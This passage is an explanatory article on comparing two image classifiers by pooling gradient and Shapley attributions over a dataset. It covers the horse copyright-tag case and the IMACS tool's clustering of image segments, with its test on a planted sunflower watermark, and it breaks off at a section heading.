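# Comparing two image classifiers through gradient attributions pooled over a dataset

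## What is compared when two classifiers are compared by their attributions?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list of classes such as "horse" and "boat". People usually choose between two classifiers by accuracy, the share of test images that each one labels correctly. They can also compare the classifiers by their attributions. An attribution is a number for how much a pixel or region of an image contributed to a model's score for a class. The attributions of all the pixels in an image form its attribution map, usually drawn as a heatmap. Researchers can run both models on the same set of images, called an evaluation set, compute each model's map for every image, and check whether the two models rely on the same parts of the pictures.

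Two classifiers can have almost the same score but rely on different parts of an image. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a Fisher vector model with a deep neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public photograph dataset with twenty object classes. A Fisher vector model is an older design that condenses the statistics of many small image patches into one long vector and passes it to a linear classifier. On the class "horse", the Fisher vector model reached an average precision of 80.45% and the deep network 81.60%. Average precision measures how well a model ranks images that contain a horse above those that do not. The deep network's attributions fell on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector model's attribution fell on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner of the image. When the researchers removed the tag, the Fisher vector model's attribution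 map changed completely and the deep network's hardly changed.

Averaged over the twenty classes, the deep network led by 72.12% to 59.99%, so the two models were nearly tied only on horses and a few other classes. But someone choosing a horse detector from the scores alone would have had almost no basis for the choice, even though one of them had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used.

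### Why accuracy and a few heatmaps are not enough

Accuracy could not reveal reliance on the tag because the test photographs carried it too. A shortcut present in both the training and test sets raises accuracy as much on one as on the other.

A confusion matrix, which counts how many images of each true class a model assigned to each class, is more detailed but has the same limitation. If models A and B return the same label on every image, their confusion matrices are identical, even if the models relied on different pixels. *IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2022) compares two models' attributions over a dataset because performance metrics can leave out a model's specific failure modes and the patterns it learned.

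The horse case is not isolated. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several architectures to predict how authentic people would judge AI-generated images to be. The attribution maps of different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even where the models predicted the ratings about equally well. The task was regression on human ratings, not classification, so the result applies to classifiers only by analogy, but the analogy seems close.

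A heatmap of a single horse photograph does highlight the tag, but a few heatmaps are a poor guide to how a model behaves across a dataset. If a model relies on a tag in one image out of twenty, ten images picked at random will include no such case about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). It is just as easy to read too much into a pattern that does appear. If three maps out of ten highlight the background, the true share over the evaluation set could lie anywhere between about 7% and 65% at the usual 95% confidence level. Both calculations assume that the ten images are picked at random, which people seldom do.

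This is why the comparison uses a dataset rather than single images. Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, call dataset-level explanations "essential complements" to single-image examples, and mention aggregating attribution maps over a test set as one way to get them. Bach and colleagues averaged the maps over a random sample of images from the horse class. The bottom-left corner still stood out for the Fisher vector model, which is much better evidence than one photograph.

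### From a class score to an attribution map

Every attribution explains a particular number, the class score. A classification network computes for each class $c$ a raw score $S_c$, called the logit, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The choice between logit and probability matters because a class's probability can rise only because the logits of other classes fell. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a logit of 5 for "horse" and 3 for "cow". The probability of "horse" is 0.88. If a change to the image lowers the cow logit to 1 and leaves the horse logit at 5, the probability of "horse" rises to 0.98. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit for this reason.

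The method of Simonyan and colleagues, the input gradient, is the simplest of those discussed here. It is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value at a given image, and it measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value over the three colour channels, so their map has no signs and cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

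A gradient measures sensitivity at one point, though, which is not the same as contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only input and so accounts for the whole increase in the output. Deep networks flatten in the same way, so a pixel that raised the score a great deal can receive zero attribution.

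Integrated Gradients, the method they propose, sums the gradients along a straight path from a reference image $x'$ to the actual image $x$. For a score $F$ and pixel $i$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For images the reference is commonly black. In practice a program replaces the integral by a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%. On the flat function above, with a reference of 0, the method gives $x$ an attribution of 1, as it should. More generally it has a property called completeness, which says that the attributions account for the whole change in score between reference and image:

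$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If models A and B give an image the same score, and also give the reference image the same score, completeness implies that their attributions have the same total. The attributions can then differ only in how they distribute that total over the image. If model B assigns more to the copyright tag than model A does, it must assign that much less to the rest of the image.

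The result also depends on the reference image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly. With (1, 0) as the reference, all of it goes to $x_2$. Neither attribution is wrong, but they explain changes from different starting points, so a comparison of two models has to use the same reference for both. If that reference is black, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives every black pixel an attribution of zero under every model, even when the pixel is part of a nose or hoof that matters to the classification.

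Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, reaches the pixels by another route. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a way to break a classifier's decision down into contributions of single pixels. It starts from the output score and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit divides the relevance it received among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each of them put in. A unit with relevance 2 and inputs that contributed 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 and 0.5. Nothing is lost on the way, which is the conservation rule:

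$$\sum_i R_i^{(k)} = \sum_j R_j^{(k+1)}$$

where $R_i^{(k)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $k$. Applied from the output down to the image, the rule makes the pixel relevances add up to the score. Real implementations bend it. To avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, a common variant adds a small stabiliser to the denominator, and the stabiliser absorbs or creates some relevance. The Fisher vector maps in the horse experiment used that variant, because it gave the best maps in the researchers' tests, so they do not obey strict conservation.

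LRP attributions depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes, which is a more serious problem for comparing models. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that return the same output for every input but receive different LRP attributions. Integrated Gradients gives both networks the same attributions. With LRP, some of the difference between model A and model B may therefore come only from how they are built.

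Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are $d$ regions of the image, and $v(T)$ is the class score when only the regions in the set $T$ are visible and something neutral, such as a blur, covers the rest. The Shapley value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr)$$

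where $N$ is the set of all regions. The formula looks worse than it is. Uncover the regions one by one in a random order and note how much the score changes when region $i$ appears; the Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. With two regions there are only two orders. The scores below are invented, for a photograph with a horse and a tag:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
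| Score, nothing visible | 0 | 0 |
| Score, only the horse visible | 4 | 1 |
| Score, only the tag visible | 0 | 4 |
| Score, both visible | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Shapley value of the horse | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| Shapley value of the tag | 0.25 | 3.75 |

Both models score the full picture at 4.5, and the Shapley values in each column add up to 4.5. The horse's value is 3.5 points lower in B than in A, and the tag's is 3.5 points higher.

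Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's score for every subset of regions. For 16 regions, that means running the model 65,536 times. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 regions, so nobody computes exact values for single pixels.

The input gradient and Integrated Gradients use gradients, while Shapley values are computed by perturbing the image and need no access to the inside of the network. LRP is closer to the gradient methods because it also runs backwards through the layers, though it uses its own rule for distributing relevance in place of the ordinary derivative. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that one common form of LRP, without its stabiliser, equals the input multiplied by its gradient, up to a scaling factor.

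### Grouping regions from different images

An attribution map covers a single image. Pooling maps requires deciding which patches in different photographs show the same kind of thing, and many methods use embeddings for this. An embedding is the vector that a trained network assigns to an image or a cut-out piece of one, read from a late layer. Similar pictures get nearby vectors, so two copyright tags should end up close to each other and far from a horse's mane. Each trained network has its own embedding space, so vectors from model A can't be compared directly with vectors from model B. Schoop and colleagues therefore embed the pieces from both models with an independent third network.

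K-means then sorts the vectors into groups called clusters. The user chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres among the vectors. It assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The algorithm always returns $k$ clusters, even if the images don't contain $k$ distinct kinds of thing, and different starting centres can produce different clusters.

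### The four choices

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Pooling over a dataset adds more assumptions. To compare two models at that level, researchers have to choose which score to explain, what unit to attribute it to, how to match units from different images, and which statistic to compare between the models. Two studies of the same pair of classifiers can disagree only because they made these choices differently.

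Attributions depend on the scale of the score they explain. If model B is model A with every logit doubled, it gives every image the same label as A, but its Integrated Gradients attributions, computed on the logits, are twice as large. Comparing them directly would make B appear to rely more heavily on every feature. Probabilities share a range from 0 to 1, but they flatten out near both ends. The derivative of a class probability with respect to its own logit is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The comparison also depends on which class is explained. If A labels a picture "horse" and B labels it "cow", and each map explains the model's own answer, then subtracting one map from the other mixes the difference between the models with the difference between the classes. Using the same class for both models avoids this.

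The unit of comparison can be a pixel, a segment (a region treated as one piece, such as a grid cell or the outline of an object part), or a named region, such as "eyes" or "watermark". Pixel maps keep the most detail but tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes of raw gradients. Larger units are steadier, but their pixel values have to be either added up or averaged. Adding preserves completeness, meaning that the values sum to the score, but it favours large regions. Averaging removes the advantage of size, so a small tag can count as much as a large horse, but it loses completeness.

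Bach and colleagues matched units by position, comparing attributions pixel by pixel after averaging them over all the photographs of a class with the same orientation. This worked because the tag was always in the same corner. If it had moved around the frame, its attribution would have been spread faintly over the whole average map. Clusters of embeddings can follow a feature wherever it appears, but they depend on how the embedding network measures similarity. Named features can also be followed across positions, and the reader doesn't have to guess what a cluster stands for. However, a person or another model has to label them, and a shortcut that nobody thought to name will not be listed separately.

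The usual statistic is the mean attribution difference. For a cluster or named region $G$,

$$\Delta_G = \bar\phi_B(G) - \bar\phi_A(G)$$

where $\bar\phi_A(G)$ and $\bar\phi_B(G)$ are the average attributions of $G$ under the two models. It is easy to read and to rank, but averages cancel. If model B gives a patch of grass one point more than A does in half of the images and one point less in the other half, $\Delta_G$ is zero, and the two models treat grass differently in every single picture. A histogram of the attributions under each model would show that, at the cost of more to look at. Other statistics throw away more. In the PASCAL study Bach and colleagues also divided the average relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it, one number per class and model. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector model, which fits its reliance on water for boats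 and on the tag for horses. Water and a copyright tag both count as "outside", however, and the ratio cannot tell them apart.

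## How are salient image regions clustered and scored for two models?

Schoop and colleagues built Image Model Attribution Comparison Summaries (IMACS), a program that compares two image classifiers over a dataset. The user supplies models A and B, a shared evaluation set, both models' predictions on it, and a third network that computes embeddings. IMACS picks images from the evaluation set, cuts them into grid cells, and finds the cells that matter most to each model. It then scores those cells, groups them into clusters of similar appearance, and shows how the two models' scores differ in each cluster.

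### Which images go in

The program draws a separate set of 100 images for each model, with 25 each of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. For the class "sunflower", these are sunflowers that the model recognised, other flowers that it labelled "sunflower", other flowers that it labelled as something else, and sunflowers that it missed.

Schoop and colleagues chose this balance to accentuate the differences between the models, and it supplies plenty of mistakes to study. But it also makes mistakes more common in the sample than in the evaluation set. If a model mislabels 5% of the images, mistakes still make up half of its sample, ten times their real share. A feature that mainly causes errors will therefore look more common than it is.

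An accurate model may make too few mistakes for a balanced sample. With five classes, 550 test images and 95% accuracy, a model makes about 28 mistakes across all classes, but a balanced sample for one class needs 50. The sample must then be smaller or unbalanced.

### How gradients choose five segments

IMACS divides every sampled image into a 4-by-4 grid of 16 segments and uses two gradient methods together, XRAI and Guided Integrated Gradients, to choose five of them. It then scores those five by their Shapley values. It keeps only five because scoring all 16 would take $2^{16}$ = 65,536 runs of the model per image, while scoring five takes $2^5$ = 32.

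Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) developed XRAI, which ranks regions of an image by their attribution, after finding that the attributions of single pixels could be unreliable. They tested Integrated Gradients on artificial functions of two pixels that reach 1.0 at one combination of values and no more than 0.5 at the other points of a grid. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, since changing either one lowers the output. But Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them zero, because its path crosses areas far from the peak where the function takes arbitrary values. The two attributions still added up to 1.0, which suggested that sums over regions would be more trustworthy than the attributions of single pixels.

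XRAI computes Integrated Gradients from two reference images, one black and one white. In a photograph of a black beetle, using only the black reference put the attribution on the bright background and left out the centre of the beetle. With both references, a pixel of brightness $x$ differs from black by $x$ and from white by $1-x$, so every pixel has a total weight of one.

The method also cuts the image into regions of similar pixels. It does so six times with different size settings, so that the result does not hang on one setting, and ends up with overlapping regions that cover the image about six times over. Starting from an empty mask $M$, it adds the region $s$ with the largest gain:

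$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)}$$

Here $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, and the sum includes only the region's pixels that the mask does not yet cover. XRAI repeats this until the mask fills the image or no regions are left, and ranks the regions by the order in which it added them.

Positive and negative attributions can cancel inside a region, which helps when a picture contains two classes. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' example of a photograph of a cat and a dog, adding the cat to an empty image raises the "cat" score from near 0 to 1.0, and then adding the dog lowers it to 0.6. The attributions therefore add up to about 1.0 over the cat and −0.4 over the dog, even though many of the dog's pixels have positive values. Plain gradients highlighted the edges of both animals whichever class was being explained.

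IMACS has already divided the image into cells. If these cells replace XRAI's own regions, the search only has to sort them by total attribution and add them to the mask in that order, because they are equal in size and do not overlap.

The pixel attributions come from Guided Integrated Gradients, which changes the path used by Integrated Gradients. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, traced part of the noise in the original method to its straight path from the reference to the image, along which all pixels move towards their final values at the same rate. This path can pass through images where pixels unrelated to the class have large gradients, and these gradients do not always cancel out in the sum.

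Guided Integrated Gradients builds its path from the reference to the image step by step. At each step, it computes the gradients, selects the 10% of pixels with the smallest absolute gradients among those that have not reached their final values, and moves only the selected pixels towards those values. The pixels to which the model is most sensitive at that step are changed later. Completeness still holds because it holds for any path from the reference to the image.

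Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real photograph, so Kapishnikov and colleagues built a test with a known answer. A path that starts and ends at the same image, passing through random points in between, should give every pixel an attribution of zero. Across 10,000 such paths, the guided method's squared error was 19% to 28% of that of Integrated Gradients, depending on the network.

They also checked whether the attributions fell on objects that people had marked. On ImageNet photographs and an Inception network, Integrated Gradients alone scored 0.655 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. XRAI scored 0.765 with ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.829 with the guided version. This result is less relevant to shortcuts, because if a model relies on a watermark, a correct attribution map should fall on the watermark and score badly. Another test, which needed no human markings,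 showed the model only the highlighted regions and measured its confidence. The guided version was ahead there too, but only by 0.752 to 0.736.

On retinal photographs, the unrestricted guided path scored 0.619 on the marking test, well below the 0.833 of Integrated Gradients. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the score to 0.863. People who use IMACS on medical or satellite images should probably check which version they are running.

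A path that depends on the model also makes comparing models awkward, because A and B get explanations along different paths even with the same image and reference. This matters less in IMACS, which uses the gradients only to decide which cells to keep. The program computes the gradients for the model's five highest-scoring classes, sorts the cells by attribution and keeps the top five. With 100 images, that makes 500 segments for each model, and each segment later receives scores for up to five classes. A cell kept because it counts towards "daisy" can later appear in a display about "sunflower".

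### Scoring segments by hiding them

After this, IMACS uses perturbation instead of gradients. It hides segments and reruns the model to compute Shapley values, which are the final attributions. This is easy to miss because the abstract of the IMACS paper describes the method as combining "gradient-based model attributions" with aggregation and visualization.

Shapley scoring helps identify unimportant cells that were wrongly selected from the gradients, because hiding such a cell changes little and its Shapley value comes out near zero. But an important cell that was wrongly rejected never receives a score, and no later step in the program recovers it.

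Raw XRAI values should not be pooled directly over a dataset, because they are specific to each image and cannot be compared between images. *Predicting Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) gives this warning in a study of a network that predicts from a screenshot whether people will think they can tap a button. It adds that values may be comparable between images if they add up to the predicted probability. Shapley values add up to a difference between two scores, so they are better suited to averaging over a dataset. The study applies its warning to gradient methods in general, which seems too broad, since Integrated Gradients values also add up to a score difference.

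Schoop and colleagues describe hiding the chosen segments in the input image, which implies that the other eleven cells stay sharp throughout. The five Shapley values then add up to the score of the full image minus its score with those five cells hidden. If the other eleven cells are enough for the model to recognise a sunflower, all five values can be small even though the model's confidence is high.

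IMACS hides a segment by blurring it instead of using a simpler grey fill, because the model may never have seen images with missing parts and grey may itself be associated with a class. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem for common ways of removing pixels, such as blacking them out. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces one of its examples, a photograph of a flatworm with some regions removed. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled it a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling no matter which regions were missing, and seemed to respond to the pattern of the gaps. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, kept its label or chose a reasonable one.

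The effect is probably weaker in IMACS because blurring softens the gaps and IMACS hides at most five of sixteen cells. It could still matter when A is a convolutional network and B is a transformer, since some of the difference in their Shapley values may come from how each network reacts to blurred squares, regardless of what the squares contained.

An invented example illustrates the scoring. A photograph of a sunflower has two segments of interest, a watermark W and petals P. The table gives each model's probability for "sunflower" when different segments are visible.

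| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither visible | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only W visible | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Only P visible | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Both visible | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Shapley value of W | 0 | 0.525 |
| Shapley value of P | 0.80 | 0.325 |

For model B, the watermark adds 0.80 if it appears before the petals and 0.25 if it appears after them. The petals add 0.60 if they come first and 0.05 if they come second. The Shapley values are the averages:

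$$\phi_W = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.90-0.10)+(0.95-0.70)\bigr] = 0.525$$

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.70-0.10)+(0.95-0.90)\bigr] = 0.325$$

Model B's scores for the watermark and the petals add up to 0.85, the rise from 0.10 to 0.95. For model A, the watermark adds nothing and the petals add 0.80 in either order. Subtracting A's scores from B's gives 0.525 for the watermark and −0.475 for the petals.

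Hiding one segment at a time from the full picture would take less compute. For model B, that gives 0.25 for the watermark and 0.05 for the petals, which leaves most of the 0.85 unexplained. When one segment is hidden, the model can still use the other, so each looks unimportant.

The petals receive only 0.325 under model B because they share the credit with the watermark. This low value does not mean that B has failed to learn what petals look like, since petals alone take its score to 0.70. In the same photograph without a watermark, the petals would receive 0.60 under B, provided that the plain background in W's place adds nothing. If half the photographs behind a cluster of petals carry a watermark, the cluster's average under B would be about 0.46. Removing the watermarks would raise it to 0.60, with no change in the model or the petals.

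### Sorting the segments into clusters

IMACS combines the segments from both models, 1,000 in total. It runs each segment as a separate image through Inception-V2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and takes the embedding from the final pooling layer. K-means then groups the embeddings into as many clusters as the user chooses.

The attributions do not influence the clustering. Watermarks end up in one cluster if Inception-V2 represents them similarly, regardless of their attributions from models A and B. IMACS then averages the attributions within each cluster, using the segments from model A's images for A's average and those from model B's images for B's. A large difference between the two averages is therefore not a result of clustering the segments by attribution score.

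### Three ways of looking at the clusters

The cluster histogram shows which features the models use and how much each feature counts compared with the others. Each cluster has one histogram per model, built from thumbnails of its segments. Segments with higher attributions lie further to the right, and all clusters share the same horizontal scale. A reader can quickly see whether watermarks score high for model B but near zero for model A. The columns stop at five thumbnails to save space, so their height does not show how many segments have a particular score.

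To find where the two models disagree most, the user turns to the concept cluster view. It shows each cluster as two rows of thumbnails, one for each model, ordered from the highest attribution to the lowest. The colour of a thumbnail's border marks it as part of a true or false positive or negative, and a bar gives its attribution. Next to the rows are three small charts:

- the number of segments that each model's images contributed
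- the full histogram of attributions under each model
- the average attribution under each model, beside the highest average in any cluster

If both averages are close to zero, the cluster matters little to either model. A histogram with two separate peaks may mean that the cluster mixes two visual patterns, such as watermarks and leaves.

Schoop and colleagues order the clusters by mean attribution difference, with the largest disparities at the top. In *Exploratory and Explanatory Tools for ML Application Development*, a dissertation with a chapter on IMACS, Schoop (2022) labels the same list "sorted by agreement (most positive first)", which does not quite match the first description. If the program sorts by the signed difference, B minus A, features on which A relies much more heavily than B end up at the bottom. A user who wants both kinds of difference would need to look at both ends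 of the list or sort by absolute value.

The confusion matrix view shows how a feature relates to a model's mistakes. For each model, it sorts one cluster's segments into four boxes according to whether the image was a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. Many watermarks among model B's false positives would suggest that the watermark leads B to predict sunflowers where there are none. Their number is not an error rate, though, because the sampling fixed the number of mistakes in advance.

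Schoop and colleagues also tried other arrangements. Sorting segments by their distance from the cluster's centre puts the most typical ones first, which makes the cluster easier to interpret. Sorting clusters by their highest average attribution would put the most important features at the top instead of the most contested ones. They also suggest restricting the sample to images on which the models confidently disagree, or the displays to false positives. These options can give quite different impressions of the same two models, and the choice depends on whether the user wants to explain errors or describe normal behaviour.

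### What the grid, the embedding and the number of clusters decide

A grid is drawn without regard to the contents of the image. If a square watermark half as wide as a cell is placed at random in the image, it lies entirely inside one cell only about a third of the time. Otherwise the grid cuts it into two or four pieces. A cell that contains mostly grass and a sliver of watermark may be put in a cluster of grass, where its high attribution looks like evidence that the model relies on grass. The watermark's attribution is also divided among the pieces, and if either half is enough for the model to recognise the watermark, hiding one half at a time barely changes the score.

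Still, the grid has some merit for comparing models. All cells have the same area, so no region gains importance from its size, and the boundaries are identical for both models. Schoop and colleagues chose the grid for simplicity and mention methods that group similar pixels as a possible replacement. These methods would keep more objects whole but produce regions of unequal area.

The embedding network determines which segments count as similar. Schoop and colleagues rely on earlier findings that networks trained on large photograph collections give similar embeddings to images that look similar to people. But Inception-V2 was trained on whole photographs, and here each input is only a sixteenth of one. The assumption that embeddings match human judgments of similarity is also weaker for pictures unlike the training data. In a medical scan, two kinds of tissue might get almost the same embedding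 from a network trained on everyday photographs, even though model B distinguishes them. Both would then fall in one cluster, and averaging over it would hide B's distinction.

The same can happen if the user asks for too few clusters. For example, if 40 watermarks and 60 leaves share a cluster, and the models differ by 0.525 on each watermark but agree on each leaf, the cluster's mean attribution difference is 0.21. It could rank well below clusters with a moderate difference throughout. If the user asks for too many clusters, a few odd images can determine a cluster's mean. Dividing 1,000 segments into 50 clusters leaves 20 per cluster on average, about ten for each model. IMACS does not choose the number of clusters for the user, so trying several is a sensible way to see which differences persist.

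Clusters also lose each segment's position and context. IMACS might well collect the copyright tags from the horse photographs in one cluster, but the display would not show that they all came from the same corner. Schoop and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest summarizing where the highly attributed segments lie and showing the original image when the user points at a thumbnail.

The lost context can change what a segment seems to mean. In the tappability study, text beside a button often received high attribution because it made the button look tappable, although the text itself might not be. If that text were cut out and placed in a cluster of text, it would suggest that the network treated words as tappable. A segment's Shapley value also depends on its surroundings, as the petals in the worked example show, but the thumbnail leaves them out. Replacing clusters with named regions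 would not remove this dependence.

### Differences that come from separate samples

The most serious problem for a comparison is that models A and B each have their own images and selected segments. Their averages in a cluster can therefore differ even if both models score every shared segment identically.

Suppose that both models give a petal segment 0.30 in a close-up and 0.10 in a photograph taken from far away. They treat backgrounds differently, so they make different mistakes, and the balanced sampling draws different images for them. Model A's images put 40 close-up petals and 10 distant ones into the petal cluster. Model B's put in 10 and 40. The averages are

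$$\bar\phi_A = \frac{40 \times 0.30 + 10 \times 0.10}{50} = 0.26 \qquad \bar\phi_B = \frac{10 \times 0.30 + 40 \times 0.10}{50} = 0.14$$

and the mean attribution difference is −0.12. A reader would conclude that B pays much less attention to petals, which is false. The chart of how many segments each model contributed gives no warning, since it shows 50 for both. The full histograms might, because both would have peaks at 0.10 and 0.30, only with different heights.

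Selecting only five segments per image can cause the same problem even when both models are run on the same images. The next table shows leaf segments from four photographs that are in both samples. Each leaf gets the same score from both models, but in the third photograph five other segments score higher for model A, so the leaf is not selected for that model.

| | Score under both models | Kept for model A | Kept for model B |
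|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf in photograph 1 | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| Leaf in photograph 2 | 0.20 | yes | yes |
| Leaf in photograph 3 | 0.10 | no | yes |
| Leaf in photograph 4 | 0.05 | no | no |
| Average of the kept leaves | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Model A now appears to rely more on leaves because it relies more on something else. Neither average describes leaves in general. The average over all four photographs is about 0.16 for both models.

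Selection can even change a single segment's score. In the watermark example, suppose the petals are not among the cells chosen for model B. They stay sharp in every version of the image, so model B has only two scores, 0.70 without the watermark and 0.95 with it. The watermark's Shapley value is then 0.25 instead of 0.525. Shapley values divide credit among the selected segments, so comparing A with B on one segment is fair only if the same other segments were selected for both.

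When a cluster contains more segments from one model's images than from the other's, Schoop and colleagues treat the imbalance as a clue. If A has many false positives that B gets right, a cluster made up mostly of A's segments may show what caused those errors. This is a reasonable use of the counts, but it doesn't make the two averages comparable, and the program uses those averages to order the clusters.

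The remedy is to score one common pool of segments under both models. The user merges the two samples into a single set of up to 200 images. For each image, the pool takes every cell that the screening chose for either model, at most ten. Both models then run on the same blurred versions of the image, with the same cells taking part and the same class explained. For a cluster $G$ of such segments, the mean attribution difference becomes an average of differences on individual segments:

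$$\Delta_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{s \in G}\bigl(\phi_B(s) - \phi_A(s)\bigr)$$

In the petal and leaf examples, every term is zero, so the result is zero. The individual differences are also worth plotting, because positive and negative values can cancel in the average. The program can also record which model's screening chose each cell, to preserve the information in the counts.

This takes more computation. Ten cells have 1,024 subsets, so 200 images and two models need up to 409,600 runs, compared with 6,400 for the Shapley step in the original design. An alternative is to skip screening and estimate the Shapley values of all 16 cells by uncovering them in a limited number of random orders. Sixty orders take about 960 runs per image and model. Screening also takes computation. With the 200 steps that Kapishnikov and colleagues used to test the guided method, explaining five classes requires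 1,000 gradient computations per image. On a grid this coarse, random orders may therefore take no more computation than choosing cells by gradient, and they avoid the risk of screening out an important cell. The estimates contain some random error, but averaging over a cluster reduces it. Gradient screening makes more sense for images cut into hundreds of segments.

Using the same images for both models does not correct for the oversampling of mistakes. To estimate the mean attribution difference over the whole evaluation set, the user has to draw images at random or weight the sampled images to restore their real proportions. The user can also divide the shared images into those that both models label correctly, those that only A or only B labels correctly, and those that both mislabel. The images that only one model labels correctly are probably the best place to look for a feature that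 explains why the models' labels differ.

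## What did clustered attributions reveal about a planted watermark and about satellite images?

Schoop and colleagues tried IMACS on three pairs of classifiers. In the first pair, one model had learned to use a shortcut, a watermark that the researchers had added to photographs of sunflowers. In the second, one model was untrained. In the third, both models classified land from above, but one was trained on European satellite images and the other on American aerial photographs. This was the only pair whose main difference the researchers did not know in advance.

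### The watermark on the sunflowers

TF-Flowers is a public set of 3,670 photographs in five classes: tulips, daisies, dandelions, roses and sunflowers. Schoop and colleagues used 85% of it for training and 15% for testing. They trained model A on the original photographs and model B on a copy in which half of the sunflower images carried a watermark, the word "IMACS", at a random position. They built an extra test set with the same watermark on half of the images in every class.

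| Accuracy | Model A (baseline) | Model B (watermark-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| On the model's own test set | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| With a watermark on half of all test images | 95.1% | 79.6% |

Model A's accuracy hardly changed, so the watermark does not hide much of the flowers. Model B's accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points. If it still labelled about 92% of the unmarked images correctly, it must have labelled only about 67% of the marked ones correctly. The watermark therefore often caused errors, but Model B still labelled most marked images correctly.

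Schoop and colleagues then ran IMACS with three clusters on the class "sunflower". One cluster consisted almost entirely of watermarks. Most of these segments had attributions near zero under model A, but some accounted for almost the whole prediction under model B. This cluster had the highest average attribution of any cluster under B. Another cluster mixed sunflower parts with watermarks, and the watermarks in it often had higher attributions than the petals under B. In the confusion matrix view of this mixed cluster, watermarks were common among B's false positives.

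Because the watermark's position was random, averaging the maps pixel by pixel would probably have missed it, which makes this a better test than a fixed position would have been. Clustering by appearance grouped most of the copies together. However, the watermark was otherwise easy to detect, since every copy showed the same printed word, which looks like nothing else in a photograph of flowers, and an embedding network can easily group such copies. A shortcut such as soft evening light or a blurred background would probably not cluster as neatly. Even here, some of the watermarks were clustered with petals, and that cluster's average cannot separate the two. The watermark cluster ranked first by difference between the models, but with only three clusters this is a weak test of the ranking.

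A watermark that stands out in an attribution map is weak evidence of a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that five gradient-based and related methods rated a watermarked area about twice as important as the image average, even in models that had never seen a watermark in training. IMACS is less exposed to this problem because it compares B with a model that did not learn the shortcut, and because its final scores come from blurring segments and rerunning the model. The watermark cluster included watermark segments from model A's images. The gradient screening had kept these segments even though model A made almost no use of them, and the Shapley step then scored them near zero. This may show the Shapley step correcting the screening, but the screening keeps five cells out of sixteen, so nearly a third of all watermarked cells would get through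 by chance.

The experiment supports the claim that IMACS can display a strong shortcut and show what it looks like. It is much weaker evidence that IMACS can find a shortcut nobody knows about. Schoop and colleagues knew which class to examine and what to look for, and the accuracy on the marked test set had already exposed the problem. A tool like IMACS would be most useful to someone who did not know about the watermark, but that person would not have built the marked test set and so would have had no marked tulips or roses to run IMACS on. The watermark would have appeared only on sunflowers, where it leads to correct answers, and not among the false positives. The cluster of watermarks might still have revealed the shortcut, but Schoop and colleagues do not report that test.

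### Too few mistakes for the sample

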